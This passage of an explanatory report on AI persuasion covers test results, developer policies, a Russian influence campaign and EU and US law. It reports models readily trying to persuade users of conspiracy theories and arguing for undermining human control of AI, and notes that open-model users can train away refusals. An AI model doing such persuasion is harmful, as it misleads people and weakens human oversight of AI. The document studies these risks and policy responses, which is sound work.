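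The test's instructions put some pressure on the models by telling them to persuade as if their lives depended on it. When Kowal and colleagues removed that sentence and another describing the exercise as research, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash tried less often. Since the rate rose and fell from one Gemini release to the next, a good result for one model does little to guarantee a good result for the next. Developers have since replaced all the models in the table, so the results don't show how current ones behave.

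GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI. Earlier models refused almost none.

### Arming everyone or taking sides

Developers can easily decide that a model should refuse to recruit terrorists. Deciding how it should handle a conspiracy theory is harder, and an argument about immigration is harder still. A model that writes for any side helps everyone persuade, including people who know they are wrong, but refusing some sides lets the model's developer influence public debate.

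OpenAI mostly favours letting everyone use AI to argue. Its October 2025 rules treat refusing to discuss a divisive subject as an agenda in itself, on the grounds that silence favours the status quo. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also argues for wide access to AI over control by a few. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, but generally to keep its own political opinions to itself.

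Helping both sides equally seems right for questions such as whether to close a city centre to cars, because reasonable people disagree about them and neither company has any special authority to settle them. It is much less attractive when one side is wrong. Several models were about as persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them, so helping both sides equally on that subject means supporting false claims as much as true ones.

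A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by restricting how its AI argues instead of which side it argues for. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them. Under such a rule, both referendum campaigns could still get help because both have plenty of accurate arguments to make, but someone trying to prove that phone masts cause cancer would struggle.

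The developer would still have to decide what is accurate. That gives it less power than choosing which policies to support, but it could make serious mistakes, especially in the first days after an assassination attempt or early in an epidemic. The rule also wouldn't stop a model from misleading people with carefully chosen facts.

Outsiders could at least check whether a developer was being fair. They could ask its model to argue for and against several hundred policies, then compare how often it refused each side and how long and accurate its answers were. If it refused 15% of requests from one side and 2% from the other, the developer would need to explain the difference. An uneven refusal rate would matter most if all the leading models leaned the same way, because a campaign that one model refused could not easily switch to another.

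### Banning uses and catching them

A request for a letter to a councillor looks the same whether it comes from one resident or from a campaign that wants 20,000 like it, so a model can't refuse only the campaign's requests. Developers therefore also make rules about how people use what a model writes.

OpenAI's usage policies, as the October 2025 Model Spec describes them, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. OpenAI's rules for its models allow ChatGPT to write a speech for a candidate, but a campaign that uses ChatGPT to produce its speeches appears to be breaking the usage policies. In practice, the ban mainly restrains those who obey it voluntarily or are conspicuous enough for OpenAI to notice. Anthropic loosened its rules in September 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception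 and voter targeting.

A narrower ban is fairer to a small charity that wants help with a leaflet, but it requires the developer to work out which users are deceiving people, which can take careful investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work under false names and a "sovereignty" index that made Russia look good. OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts promoting the institute to Russia and banned them, though the campaign seemed to have reached few people.

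A model could hardly have caught this by refusing requests, because a post praising national sovereignty is harmless in itself and the deception was about who was behind it.

### Shorter, slower replies

Developers could also limit how much and how fast bots write when they try to persuade people, without restricting what they argue. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as coached debaters, it only tied with them. Unlike a refusal, similar limits on bots wouldn't require the developer to judge which side was right, and outsiders could easily check whether a bot complied.

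The results of that experiment show roughly what the limits would achieve. The coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points and the unrestricted AI had an effect of 13.8, so slowing the AI down removed 4.1 points, or about 30% of its effect. A campaign could make up for that by holding about 40% more conversations. A bot that takes a minute and a half over each reply can still talk to 10,000 people at once, which no team of debaters could do. But finding 40% more people willing to talk would be difficult, so the limits might still reduce a campaign's total influence.

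These measures would also have drawbacks. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement wants a full answer immediately, and the developer would have to distinguish that conversation from one in which the bot is working for someone else. Slowing the reply would not help the sister, because her brother can wait a minute before forwarding it. People also found the slower AI more human-like, which developers should especially avoid in a bot that might be pretending to be a person.

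A gentler version would have persuasive bots give two or three reasons by default and more if the target asked. This would build into the software the norm of sending no more than the other person can answer. Curious people could learn as much as they wanted, but nobody has tested whether this default would make the bots less persuasive.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these limits applies to people who run an open model on their own computers. The original developer can't see what they do with it, slow their use or close their accounts. These users can also train away the model's refusals and add a system that picks the most persuasive of several drafts.

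In a five-week student project, Begmuratov used FAR.AI's test to check whether four open models would try to persuade users of 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories. The models did so for 85–100% of the statements. In small models, safety training also worked less well in Uzbek, which suggests that people who speak less common languages may have weaker protection.

Developers' limits are still useful, because many deployers will use whatever is most convenient, and the chatbots that voters already consult run on their developers' own systems. But a determined influence operation can get around the limits, so some rules have to apply to what people do with AI, whichever model they use. Phone companies and social networks can restrict how many messages an account sends, and governments can punish the deployer.

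### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known ban on AI manipulation, which has applied since 2 February 2025. A practice breaks it only if all of the following are true:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
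- The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

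These conditions exclude most of the persuasion discussed so far. A bot that gives a voter 37 true facts probably isn't using a manipulative technique. A bot that poses as a rape victim on r/ChangeMyView is plainly deceptive, but it would be hard to show that a reader who changed their mind about a social question suffered significant harm. The ban would more easily cover a bot that frightened an elderly man into handing over his savings. The ban therefore addresses harmful outcomes better than damage to people's judgement.

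The Act's disclosure rules apply more widely. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a campaign's texting bot but not the man who sends his sister a chatbot's words, because she isn't interacting with the chatbot. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign can therefore avoid labelling a leaflet by having an editor review it and take responsibility for it, which is defensible if the aim is to make somebody accountable for its contents.

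Labels like these do little to make AI less persuasive, and the Act doesn't require a bot to disclose who it is arguing for. Another EU regulation, which has applied to political advertising since October 2025, comes closer to giving voters the information they need. It requires political advertisements to identify their sponsors and restricts the use of personal data in targeting. It is less clear how far the regulation applies to what a chatbot says in a conversation than to a poster.

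The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for the risk of harmful manipulation, along with risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. OpenAI thereby agreed to assess much the same risk as persuasion, which it had dropped from its own framework only months earlier.

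### American law and free speech

American states have mostly passed narrower rules. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to mislead someone in California into thinking a bot is human in order to influence their vote or sell them something. Deployers aren't liable if they clearly disclose that it is a bot. The law was written for social media accounts, and it defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. It also doesn't address the use of bots to influence a council or an agency.

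More than 20 states have laws about AI in election material, but these are mainly about fake images, audio and video. Wisconsin, for example, requires campaigns to label AI-made audio and video. That rule doesn't cover written messages, so it didn't apply to the texts a bot sent to more than a million of the state's voters in 2026.

Stricter laws would face challenges under the First Amendment, which gives political speech its strongest protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous campaign leaflets. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down on free-speech grounds a California law against deceptive AI-made election content.

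The objection has force even for people who dislike AI persuasion. The campaign behind a bot has rights even though the bot doesn't, and so do voters who want to hear the campaign's case. A government that could ban arguments for being too persuasive would be tempted to ban its critics' arguments first. Requiring a bot to disclose that it is a bot is much easier to defend, since the campaign can still say whatever it likes. The Ohio leaflets were also written by people, so their readers didn't mistake a machine for a person.

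A legal limit on the length or speed of bots' replies would be a closer case. In 1949 the Supreme Court let Trenton ban loud sound trucks from its streets, whatever their message, partly because people at home couldn't escape the noise. A limit on bots would also apply to every side equally. But a voter can ignore a text more easily than a loudspeaker, and in 1976 the Court struck down limits on campaign spending because they reduced the amount of political speech. A cap on replies would deliberately reduce it too. Developers are private companies, so the First Amendment doesn't stop them from imposing the same cap themselves.
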